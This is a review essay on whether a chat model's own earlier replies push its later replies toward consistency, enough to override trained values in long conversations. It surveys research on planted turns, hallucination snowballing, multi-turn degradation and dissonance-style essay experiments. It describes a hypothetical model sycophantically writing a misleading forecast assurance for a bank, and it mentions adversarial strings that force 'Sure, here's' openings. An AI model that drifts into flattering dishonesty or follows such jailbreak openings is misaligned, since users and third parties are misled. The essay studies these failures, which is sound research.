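# Do Language Models' Own Earlier Words Override Their Trained Values in Long Interactions?

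## The claim and the background it needs

Self-consistency pressure is the influence of a language model's earlier words in a conversation that makes its later words more consistent with them. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. These assistants sometimes behave worse late in a long conversation than they would at its start, and self-consistency pressure is one possible cause.

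In an invented example, a baker asks a chat model for blunt criticism of a plan to open a second shop. The plan assumes sales will double in the first year, and the model replies that nothing in the figures supports this. The baker points out that the new site is beside a railway station, and the model concedes that doubling "isn't out of the question". They go on to discuss ovens, menus and opening hours. Twenty messages later, the baker asks for a paragraph assuring the bank that the forecast is realistic. The model writes it, though it would have declined the same request with the same figures in a fresh conversation.

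On one account, the model's own concession made the difference, because it had already written "isn't out of the question," and a paragraph calling the forecast realistic fits those words better than a refusal does. The general claim is that pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, leaves it with a pressure to stay consistent with the record of the conversation, including the story so far, the character it has played and the positions it has taken. Later training adds values such as honesty and a readiness to refuse harmful requests, but the pressure increasingly overrides them as the record grows.

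The claim has several parts, and some could be true without the others. Pressure from a model's earlier words could be real but too weak to override a well-trained refusal. It could also be as strong after one reply as after a hundred, and then the trouble with long conversations would need another explanation.

### How a reply comes about

A conversation does not change a chat model's weights, the numbers set during training. Instead, the software around the model supplies the earlier conversation as text. According to *Using the Messages API*, an Anthropic guide for developers who build on Claude, the service is stateless, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation with each request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests. The model's context is everything it can read when it writes its next reply, including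 its own earlier replies.

Anthropic also tells developers that those earlier replies need not have come from Claude. Anyone who controls the transcript can write them. Experimenters do this when they insert a planted turn, a reply they write themselves and place in the conversation as if the model had given it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, plants a single "Yes" or "No" and measures how it affects the model's answer to a different question.

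Within a single reply, this loop runs once per token (a word or piece of a word). The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. When the model writes its second sentence, the context already includes the first.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the consequences with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a chat model told to think of an object without naming it never settles on one. It produces each yes or no to fit the answers already in the transcript, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Only the visible transcript keeps the model's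 answers consistent, though Shanahan and colleagues point out that the model could commit to an object by writing its choice in a hidden note.

### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) shows how a single sentence provides many training examples. With "The answer is a question", the model is given "The" in one example and should predict "answer". In the next, it is given "The answer" and should predict "is", and so on to the end of the sentence. Each time, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

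The scoring depends only on whether a sentence came next, not on whether it is true or decent. To score well, a model has to learn what makes one continuation more likely than another, and in human writing much of that concerns people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a job reference, unaware that David wants the same job. Continuing the story well requires keeping track of what each of them knows and wants. People in documents also mostly continue as they began. For example, a reviewer who has partly conceded a point on page two seldom returns to flat rejection on page three without giving a reason.

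During pretraining the context always comes from somebody else. In a chat, a good part of it comes from the model. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the trouble this causes with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, with even odds. An expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model learns from records that show the expert's choice and the outcome, but not what the expert knew. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box that the expert opens. By Bayes' rule,

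P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

This prediction is right when the expert chooses, since the expert opens box 1 only if the prize is there. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about the prize, so it picks box 1 effectively at random. It then takes its own choice as part of the record, applies the same formula, and predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The correct treatment counts the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about what was true beforehand, so P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) stays at ½.

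*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language. Suppose a model has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its next prediction is based on a text that names Maxwell as the author. In human writing such statements usually rest on knowledge, so the model keeps treating Maxwell as the author. The baker's case is similar. People who concede that a forecast might come true usually have a reason. The model conceded because a concession was a likely next sentence, and then continued as though it had a reason.

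The argument has limits. The delusion depends on a hidden fact, and Ortega and colleagues note that it does less damage when the model's observations are rich enough to reveal that fact. If the baker pastes in passenger counts from the station, the model's concession should count for less. Douglas and colleagues also prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion in the limit. Developers already do something similar after pretraining, when they train a model on people's ratings of its replies. The demonstrations used small models playing simple games, so it is unclear how far this carries over to a commercial assistant. Still, the training that adds the values may also weaken the pressure from the model's earlier words, which is a difficulty for the claim.

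### Simulators, roles and the Assistant

The idea that a chat model maintains a role comes from people who worked with base models. janus used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, to generate continuous texts of up to hundreds of pages, and proposed calling such a model a "simulator". A "simulacrum" is whatever the model's text depicts, such as a person or a whole scene. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which have no aims, though some of the things that evolve under them do. On this view, the model can produce an honest adviser or a flatterer, and the text so far selects between them. Each output becomes part of the next prompt, so early output strongly affects what follows. janus warns that a premature answer could "neutralize the remainder of the process into rationalization".

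Shanahan and colleagues describe a similar idea as role-play. A developer's opening prompt describes a character in a few lines, and the model stays in the character it has played so far. The conversation then adds to this description or overrides it, so a user can, deliberately or not, lead the model into a role its designers never intended. Their paper deals mainly with base models, so it remains unclear how much of this account still applies after later training.

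Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model conversations with a user, reinforce helpful and accurate replies, and make other replies less likely. Some developers write down the values they are aiming for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training.

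Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic offer the current form of the role-play view, though they don't claim its main idea is original. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone who chats with Claude is dealing mainly with that character. This could support the claim, because if the trained values belong to the Assistant, a model drawn into another character by the transcript may stop acting on them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured such drift inside open models in *The Assistant Axis* and concluded that post-training ties models to the Assistant only loosely.

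Marks and colleagues apply their theory mainly to training. For any training example, they ask what sort of character would give this reply to that request. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also expressed a desire to harm people, which makes sense if planting security holes is evidence of a malicious character. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the broader change did not appear, because following such a request implies no malice. The claim about long conversations applies this reasoning to the transcript, treating the model's earlier replies as evidence of what sort of adviser wrote them. A concession that the user dictated word for word should therefore weigh less than one the model offered freely.

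Something close to self-consistency pressure also occurs within a single reply. Attackers have searched for near-gibberish strings that make a model begin its answer to a harmful request with words like "Sure, here's". According to Marks and colleagues, the model then infers from this opening that the Assistant is complying, and continues with a compliant answer.

They are unsure how complete their account is, and some of their own observations suggest that trained values also affect text outside the Assistant's turns. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message instead of writing its own reply. The message described a coin toss to choose between a harmless dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and broke off before the result. The model continued with the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1%. Across many variants of the test,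 its base model gave the two sides about equal probability. In another test, the model received a plain document, with no chat format, that began as a numbered recipe for making anthrax with the first step filled in. A second step would have been consistent with the text, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time. So post-training can install at least some refusals that hold even when the earlier text favors compliance, though the earlier text in that test was very short.

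### Story, character and stated position

The baker's model could be "consistent" in three senses. It could be standing by its earlier statement that doubling isn't out of the question. Armstrong studies this kind of consistency, and stresses that the conversation contains no request for the model to agree with itself. The model could instead be keeping up a character, an adviser who has grown friendly and accommodating, regardless of what that adviser said about sales. Or it could be continuing a coherent story in which a small business overcomes early doubts on its way to opening day.

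These can easily occur separately. A convincing liar stays in character by contradicting earlier statements. A story may also need a character to change. Marks and colleagues mention the television series *Breaking Bad* as the kind of plot in which an assistant might start out helpful and end up corrupt, without ever having planned it. In janus's account, characters can vanish when the scene shifts. Evidence that a model repeats its earlier opinions is therefore not evidence that it would follow a plot into misconduct.

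Models also contradict statements they have just made. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly concluded in its reasoning that it does, but began its reply by calling the equation incorrect. It then reversed itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two conflicting traits, a habit of answering "No" to questions like this and a sound knowledge of arithmetic.

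The term "self-consistency" also has two uses in the field that don't concern how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. One is a technique for improving accuracy, in which engineers run the model several times on the same question and keep the most common answer. Each run is separate, so no earlier reply can influence a later one. The other, used in *Position* (2026), a paper on how to train models, is agreement among a model's outputs in general, including between its behaviour and its own descriptions of that behaviour.

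### Four explanations of a changed answer

An ordinary transcript rarely shows why a model gave in. In the baker's conversation, the model had already conceded, both sides had been upbeat, the baker had asked for bluntness much earlier, and the baker clearly wanted a yes. Any one of these might have been enough to make the model give in, and each suggests a different experiment.

If self-consistency pressure is responsible, it matters who said the earlier words. If we moved "isn't out of the question" from the model's turn into a quotation from the baker's accountant and left the rest of the conversation unchanged, the model should become less willing to write the paragraph for the bank.

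Language models also continue patterns no matter who produced them. A model shown a few questions with answers in an unusual style will tend to answer the next one in that style. Researchers call this in-context learning because the change comes from examples in the context, not from new weights. Shanahan and colleagues describe it as the ability to "carry on in the same vein" and base much of their account of role-play on it. In a Bayesian version, each example is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. On this account, twenty messages of cheerful talk would make more cheerful talk likely, and the concession would be another instance of it. It should not matter whether those messages are labeled as the model's own, so pasting in an equal number of rosy verdicts from another adviser's files should shift the model just as much.

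An early instruction, such as the request for bluntness, may lose influence as more text follows it, even if nothing in that text works against it. In that case, neutral filler should weaken the instruction as much as a concession would. If twenty messages about converting recipes from ounces to grams replaced the railway station and the friendly planning, the model should still become less blunt.

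The baker's wishes could also have caused the model's concession. Post-training rewards replies that people like, and one by-product is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. A sycophantic model follows what the user wants now, so if the baker came back worried about debt and hoping to hear that the forecast is too high, it would agree and drop its concession. Self-consistency pressure would instead hold the model to its earlier position.

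Experiments do not always separate these explanations cleanly. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), researchers had a user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer to a factual multiple-choice question and then withdraw. They measured how much extra probability the model still gave to the wrong answer, across fourteen pairings of seven open models with two question sets. Repairs that left the conversation history in place, such as a retraction by the user, fully restored only two or three of the fourteen, while deleting the history restored all of them. Dialogue length did not explain the effect, which counts against fading instructions as the cause. The user's pressure triggered the effect, which fits deference, but a model deferring only to the user's current wishes should have recovered after the retraction. Deleting the history removed both the user's claims and any replies from the model, so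 that result cannot separate their effects. Deference may have started the error, and something in the history may then have sustained it.

### When the record is good

Self-consistency pressure does not favour bad behaviour. If the model had told the baker three times that the forecast lacked support, the same pressure would have made it more likely to say so a fourth time. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers in 2021 made a rough assistant from a base model without post-training. The researchers placed fourteen sample conversations, in which an assistant behaved helpfully, before the user's question, and the model responded helpfully too. Imitation of a pattern would explain this equally well, since the model had written none of the samples.

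A little better evidence comes from models' own words. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), researchers pressed nine reasoning models, which write out a derivation before they answer, to abandon correct answers over several rounds. Eight stuck to their answers significantly better than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without that step, by 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations. The researchers hypothesize that the written derivation anchors the model, but the comparison cannot establish this because reasoning models differ from GPT-4o in many other aspects of their training. Anthropic reports that open models stayed in the Assistant character throughout simulated coding conversations, but the users in those conversations gave them little reason to leave it.

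The effect can also be protective, which gives another way to distinguish between the explanations. If the model's own earlier replies are what matter, a long conversation is dangerous only once something has gone wrong in it, and a model that has refused steadily for a hundred messages should be harder to persuade than one reading its first. If early instructions lose influence as the conversation grows, the model that has refused for a hundred messages should be easier to persuade.

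## One earlier answer and its effect on the next

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's earlier words, even a single one, can influence the rest of the same reply. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a fresh conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

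Zhang and colleagues built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave their answer in the first word more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%, and both justified every wrong answer. The researchers then extracted the false claims from these justifications and asked the same model about them separately. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers called this "hallucination snowballing", where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

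Zhang and colleagues argue that a verdict in the first word is often a guess, because a model does a limited amount of computation before each token, and finding a factor or tracing a route takes several steps. Once "No" is in the context, the most likely text to follow is a reason for "No". They suspect that training causes this, because it rewards continuations that are consistent with what came before. If they are right, this is the same self-delusion as in the two-box example.

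The experiment does not establish this, because the researchers never changed the first word. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is also easier than finding out whether 9677 is prime, so a model could pass the check and still have invented the factors for some other reason. A follow-up gives the explanation a little more support. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", so that the reasoning came before the verdict, the errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. An early verdict may therefore cause errors, though the extra steps also gave the models more computation. Models do not always stick to a wrong first word. GPT-4 occasionally admitted its mistake and revised the answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with 3 + 5.

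### Tasks that arrive in pieces

A user can supply information later in a conversation that shows an earlier answer to be wrong. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models adjust. They split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions melting will probably say three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

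The team ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. On average, performance was 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. The rewording did not cause the drop, because models given all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, kept 95.1% of their original performance. Performance in a model's best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, so the models could often still do the task but did it much less consistently.

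On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model offered its first full solution in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think that a model attempting an early solution fills in missing details, then fails to discard them when the user says something different. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from the whole instruction, which is consistent with the model patching an old attempt. But the timing of the first solution depended on the models' own behavior, so the early and late conversations may have differed in other ways.

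On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when it received the pieces of each task one by one. Adding a final message that restated every piece raised the average to 76.6. When it received the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation, it averaged 90.9. In the last two cases, the final message contained everything the model needed, so something in the earlier conversation lowered its score by about 14 points.

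That conversation included the user's messages as well as the model's. To separate them, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed only the model's replies from the arithmetic conversations and put a short placeholder in their place. Accuracy recovered, but only in part. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) writes the finding as an inequality,

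P(correct | U, A) < P(correct | U),

where U is the user's messages so far and A is the model's earlier replies. Adding the replies lowers the chance of a correct answer, on average, in tasks of this kind. It need not do so elsewhere. In real conversations, Huang and colleagues found that dropping the model's replies modestly reduced the quality of later ones, since users often refer back to them.

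The researchers also used real conversations to test whether the amount of text alone was the problem. In one, a user asked for code based on a statistical method called UMAP and later asked for another, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting, which caused a bug. Another model, acting as a judge, flagged problems of this sort in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The researchers took the 96 that fell into the three most common categories and replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge flagged none of the new replies.

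This rules out length as the main cause, but the result is less impressive than it looks. Removing the UMAP code left no UMAP setting to carry over, and some of the flags might also have vanished if GPT-5.2 had answered a second time with the original history. It is more telling for self-consistency pressure that GPT-5.2 carried forward errors from earlier replies written by older GPT-4 models. In one of the filler conversations, it apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies. Labelling a turn as the model's may therefore be enough for the model to treat the words as its own. To show that the label matters, though, the researchers would have had to move the same words into the user's turn.

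Other researchers attribute more of the loss to communication. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated user never corrects a model's wrong assumptions, and reports that rewriting the user's input to make the intent clear recovers much of the loss. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that a neutral clarification, which changed neither the task nor the right answer, lowered eight models' scores by 4.43 percentage points on average. Some of the loss therefore occurs even when the user adds no new requirement for the model to resist.

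The loss has also shrunk. It was 33% when Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. In *You Changed Your Mind*, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition. Li et al. (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained a model to hold back from answering when it lacked information, and its performance on these tests rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. If a tendency to stick to early attempts comes from pretraining, later training can evidently reduce the harm.

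### Two conversations that differ in one word

All of these conversations differ from their comparisons in several ways at once, but Armstrong reduced the difference to a single token. The experiment covers 120 topics, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each group has six yes-or-no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Pairing every question with every other about the same topic, in both orders, gives 3,600 pairs. The model reads the first question, then a planted answer of "Yes" or "No", then the second question. In the main version, a system prompt (the developer's opening instruction) tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey.

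Armstrong tested 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The outcome is the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question, meaning the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Zero means even chances. If we write ℓ for the log-odds, q₁ and q₂ for the two questions, and a₁ for the planted answer, the coupling is

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No).

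Suppose a model is asked whether chess is a sport and then whether chess is physically demanding. In this invented example, it has a 30% chance of answering "Yes" to the second question if it answered "Yes" to the first, and a 10% chance if it answered "No". The coupling is the difference in log-odds, ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.1/0.9) = −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35. It is positive when a "Yes" to the first question makes a "Yes" to the second more likely, and negative when it makes a "Yes" less likely.

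The measure picks up changes that a user would never notice. If the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.1% to 1%, the coupling is 2.3, larger than in the chess example, though the model would still almost always answer "No". Probabilities this extreme were common, since the post-trained models gave one answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of the pairs when asked it alone. But many of the effects were large enough to matter. The planted word moved the probability of "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 18 of the 19 post-trained models, and by 71 points in the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

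The two conversations are identical except for the planted answer, so that one word must cause the whole difference. The user expresses no opinion for the model to flatter, and the conversations are too short for an instruction's influence to fade. That leaves self-consistency pressure or the more general habit of continuing a pattern. Armstrong's design cannot separate these, because the planted answer always appears in the model's own turn.

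### The commitment direction

Armstrong also looked for the effect inside the models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. For every question, Armstrong recorded this list at the planted answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracted one from the other. The difference is the question's commitment direction. It helps predict what happens in the second half of a conversation, even though it depends only on the first half. The more alike two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models.

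These directions share a large component. Armstrong averaged them into one direction per model, then removed it by resetting its level in the model's internal state to that found in ordinary text. The reset applied to every token, across a band of layers. Afterwards, at most 17% of the first answer's influence on the second remained in any model, both for questions the model was sure of and for questions it was not. Removing a random direction usually left nearly all of the influence.

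A direction calculated from three of the subject areas also worked in the fourth, so calling chess a sport and calling a tomato a fruit affect the next answer through largely the same mechanism. The models seem to rely on a crude signal, close to "the last answer was yes", and are unlikely to compute separately what each answer implies for the next question.

"Commitment" may be too strong a word for this, because removing the direction also changed answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer to commit to. Even with a gentler version of the removal, which leaves the conversation's first token untouched, Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60% of its original verdicts and Qwen3-4B kept 66%, while most of the other models kept at least 90%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

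Some of the questions ask whether foods such as tomatoes and cucumbers are fruits, vegetables or nuts. A person who has just called a tomato a fruit has some reason not to call it a vegetable as well, and someone who thinks snakes are dangerous should be less inclined to recommend one as a pet. Consistent answers to these pairs would require a negative coupling. In Qwen3-0.6B every coupling was positive, so the model tended to repeat its earlier answer even when this made its opinions inconsistent. For example, a "Yes" to "fruit" made a "Yes" to "vegetable" more likely.

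### Base models and post-trained models

The experiment's most useful evidence about where the pressure comes from is its comparison of three base models with their post-trained versions. Qwen3-4B has two post-trained versions, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is the later one.

| Base model and post-trained version | Pairs pulled the same way, before → after post-training | Average change in the probability of "Yes", before → after |
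|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63% → 44% | 9 → 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Base → Qwen3-4B | 74% → 52% | 7 → 17 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Base → Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74% → 12% | 7 → 17 points |
| Mistral-7B → Mistral-7B-Instruct | 93% → 48% | 15 → 9 points |

In all three base models, an earlier "Yes" usually makes another "Yes" more likely. The models must have learned this pull in pretraining, since base models have had no post-training and the network's design does not produce it either. When Armstrong gave the same kinds of network random weights, the link between the commitment directions and the coupling disappeared in 10 of 12 cases and was weak in the other two. This directly supports one part of the general claim, though the evidence comes from three models, two of them from the same family.

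The table gives much less support to the idea of a fixed drive that values added later have to hold back. If post-training only restrained such a drive, the pull would weaken but keep its direction. In both later versions of Qwen3-4B, however, the earlier answer moved the next one more than twice as far as in the base model, and it moved it the opposite way far more often. Of the 19 post-trained models, 15 showed a positive coupling in fewer than half of the pairs.

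Armstrong traced the change to what happens at the second question. In one test, Armstrong left the planted answer as "No" but shifted the model's internal state a fixed distance along the shared direction, towards "Yes". In the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, this made "Yes" more likely for every later question. In the post-trained Mistral, it made "Yes" less likely for 49% of questions, and in the two post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B the figures were 14% and 96%. After post-training, then, the earlier answer still changes the model's internal state, but that change no longer has a predictable effect on the next answer.

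A short instruction can also change the effect. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed a positive coupling in 12% of pairs when told to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when the system prompt described it as a helpful assistant. The weights, questions and planted answers were the same. Armstrong compared the two prompts in five other models, and the largest shift was much smaller, from 44% to 62% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

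A model may learn in pretraining that earlier answers are evidence about later ones, while post-training and the assigned role affect what it treats them as evidence for. This account fits the results better than a simple drive to agree with one's own words, which should not reverse when the role changes. It is close to the role-play view, since a survey respondent and an assistant are different characters. It is unclear why the survey role produces so much contrast in this one model, or how much of that contrast is sensible. A post-trained model that becomes less willing to call a tomato a vegetable after calling it a fruit may have become more consistent, but this would register as a weaker pull when measured by the share of positive couplings.

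The experiment also uses a very narrow kind of conversation. Armstrong inserted the first answers, and a model may recognise that it didn't write them. A bare "Yes" may also affect later answers differently from the baker's half-concession, which came with a reason and a hedge. Asking whether kale is a snack food doesn't involve a model's honesty or its readiness to refuse a harmful request, so the pressure had no trained value to override. The context contained only one earlier answer, so the results don't show whether ten would have a stronger effect.

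## Opinions a model is made to state or told it holds

An essay or a moral judgment commits a model to more than a one-word answer about chess or tomatoes does. Psychologists have long studied how such commitments change the people who make them, and researchers have recently run versions of their experiments on language models.

### Dissonance and free choice in people

People tend to defend a position once they have taken it, which psychologists call commitment. One explanation is cognitive dissonance. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and relieve it by changing one or the other. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of smokers who learn that smoking is dangerous. The rational response is to quit, but they are more likely to find fault with the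 evidence, or to think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

The classic test is the induced compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to argue for something they don't believe and then measure their opinions. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who opposes single-payer healthcare but agrees, as a favour, to write an argument for it. This person gets no new information from writing it, yet people in this position often come to view the policy more favourably.

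The theory predicts such a change mainly when the writer feels free to refuse. If an employer demanded the essay, the writer can explain it by that demand. Without such an explanation, an essay the writer apparently chose to write conflicts with their old opinion, and the opinion is easier to change than the essay. Experimenters therefore tell participants that they may argue either side, but add that the study already has plenty of essays for one side and could use more for the other.

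Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the change without appealing to discomfort. As *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, people infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as an observer would. Free choice matters in this theory too, because an essay written under orders reveals little about its writer. Bem's theory is the easier of the two to apply to a language model, because it resembles the idea that a model treats its earlier replies as evidence of what sort of character wrote them.

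The evidence that choice matters in people is weaker than it once looked. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the essay experiment in many laboratories, with students arguing for higher tuition fees. Students who had a choice were no more likely to change their attitude than students who were told to write, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. The laboratory settings may have hidden a real effect, but we can no longer safely assume that choice has this effect in people.

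### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Banaji and colleagues ran the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their first study used 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with the memory feature switched off. GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution (the bell curve). For the Putin essays, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it could freely choose which kind to write, but that one kind would be more useful.

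The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay but to give its "true perceptions" of Putin. It rated his overall leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision, each on a seven-point scale and in a separate branch of the conversation, so that no rating could affect another. In pilot runs, the model's opinion of Putin had seemed to vary from day to day and account to account, so the researchers always ran one conversation of each kind together, on the same account and day.

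They combined the four ratings into a single score, scaled so that zero is the average of all the conversations and one unit is a standard deviation. The average was 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the bell curve and −1.03 after an unfavourable essay. Cohen's d, the usual measure of such effects, divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the groups. For the favourable essays and the bell curve,

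d = (1.035 − (−0.002)) / 0.479 = 2.16.

For the unfavourable essays, d was 1.80. Lehr and colleagues point out that experiments on people produce much smaller effects, but this comparison overstates how much more GPT-4o's opinion shifted. Fifty conversations with GPT-4o all sample one model, so their starting opinions of Putin vary less than those of fifty people. Less variation makes d larger for the same shift in opinion.

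The second study had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers offered the model the apparent choice, and in the other half they told it to write the essay. The average scores were as follows.

| Essay | Ordered | Apparently chosen |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Bell curve | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the "for" and "against" essays was 1.76 when the user ordered them and 2.32 when the model had apparently chosen, so about three quarters of the effect appeared without any choice. Measured from the matching bell-curve score, choice added similar amounts to the effects of favourable essays (0.29) and unfavourable ones (0.27). The raw scores make choice seem to matter much more for favourable essays because it also raised the bell-curve scores a little.

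GPT-4o might also have written better essays when it had a choice, and then been swayed by better arguments. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity. Taking these ratings into account barely changed the effect of choice.

### What the choice was meant to show

Lehr and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for their first study, which is that a favourable essay in the context makes further favourable text more likely, regardless of who wrote it or why. They accept that this may explain the shift after essays the model was ordered to write, which dissonance theory would not predict. They argue that it cannot explain the effect of choice, because a model that merely continues the tone of its context should shift by the same amount whether or not it chose the essay. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human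 self, absorbed from human language, but say this does not make it conscious.

The problem with this argument is that the offer of a choice is also text in the model's context. Someone who chose to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone who was ordered to, and a model trained to predict human writing would likely learn this. A model that applied Bem's inference to the transcript would therefore show the choice effect even without a self or a drive to be consistent. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model predicts the same effect.

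GPT-4o's training data presumably also includes many accounts of dissonance experiments. If the multi-laboratory replication is right, GPT-4o's behaviour matches the textbooks on this point better than people's behaviour does.

Deference to the user is harder to exclude. In every Putin conversation the user had asked for a particular kind of essay, which GPT-4o could have taken as a sign of the user's opinion. Partly for this reason, Lehr and colleagues told it to set the essay aside. That instruction is also the closest the experiment comes to testing trained values, because post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and to say honestly what it thinks. The essay still affected GPT-4o's ratings, but models may have difficulty disregarding something in the context even when nothing pulls them towards consistency.

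### Essays supplied by the user

If the model's own authorship matters, an essay that someone else wrote should have less effect. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. The first rerun used the chat website, the second used OpenAI's programming interface, and the third put the whole exchange into one block of text, with labels for who had written what. In all three, the ratings of Putin followed the essay's slant, even when GPT-4o had not written it.

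This favours the simpler explanation for most of the effect, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Lehr and colleagues' argument depends mostly on the comparison between chosen and ordered essays, which Cummins and colleagues did not rerun. The model's own essay could also have had some additional influence, even though the shift appeared in both versions.

Cummins and colleagues go further and deny that the model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's, since both end up in the same context. That is too strong, because chat software marks each turn as the user's or the model's, and post-training teaches the model to treat the two differently. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and offered new data that they say invalidate the criticism.

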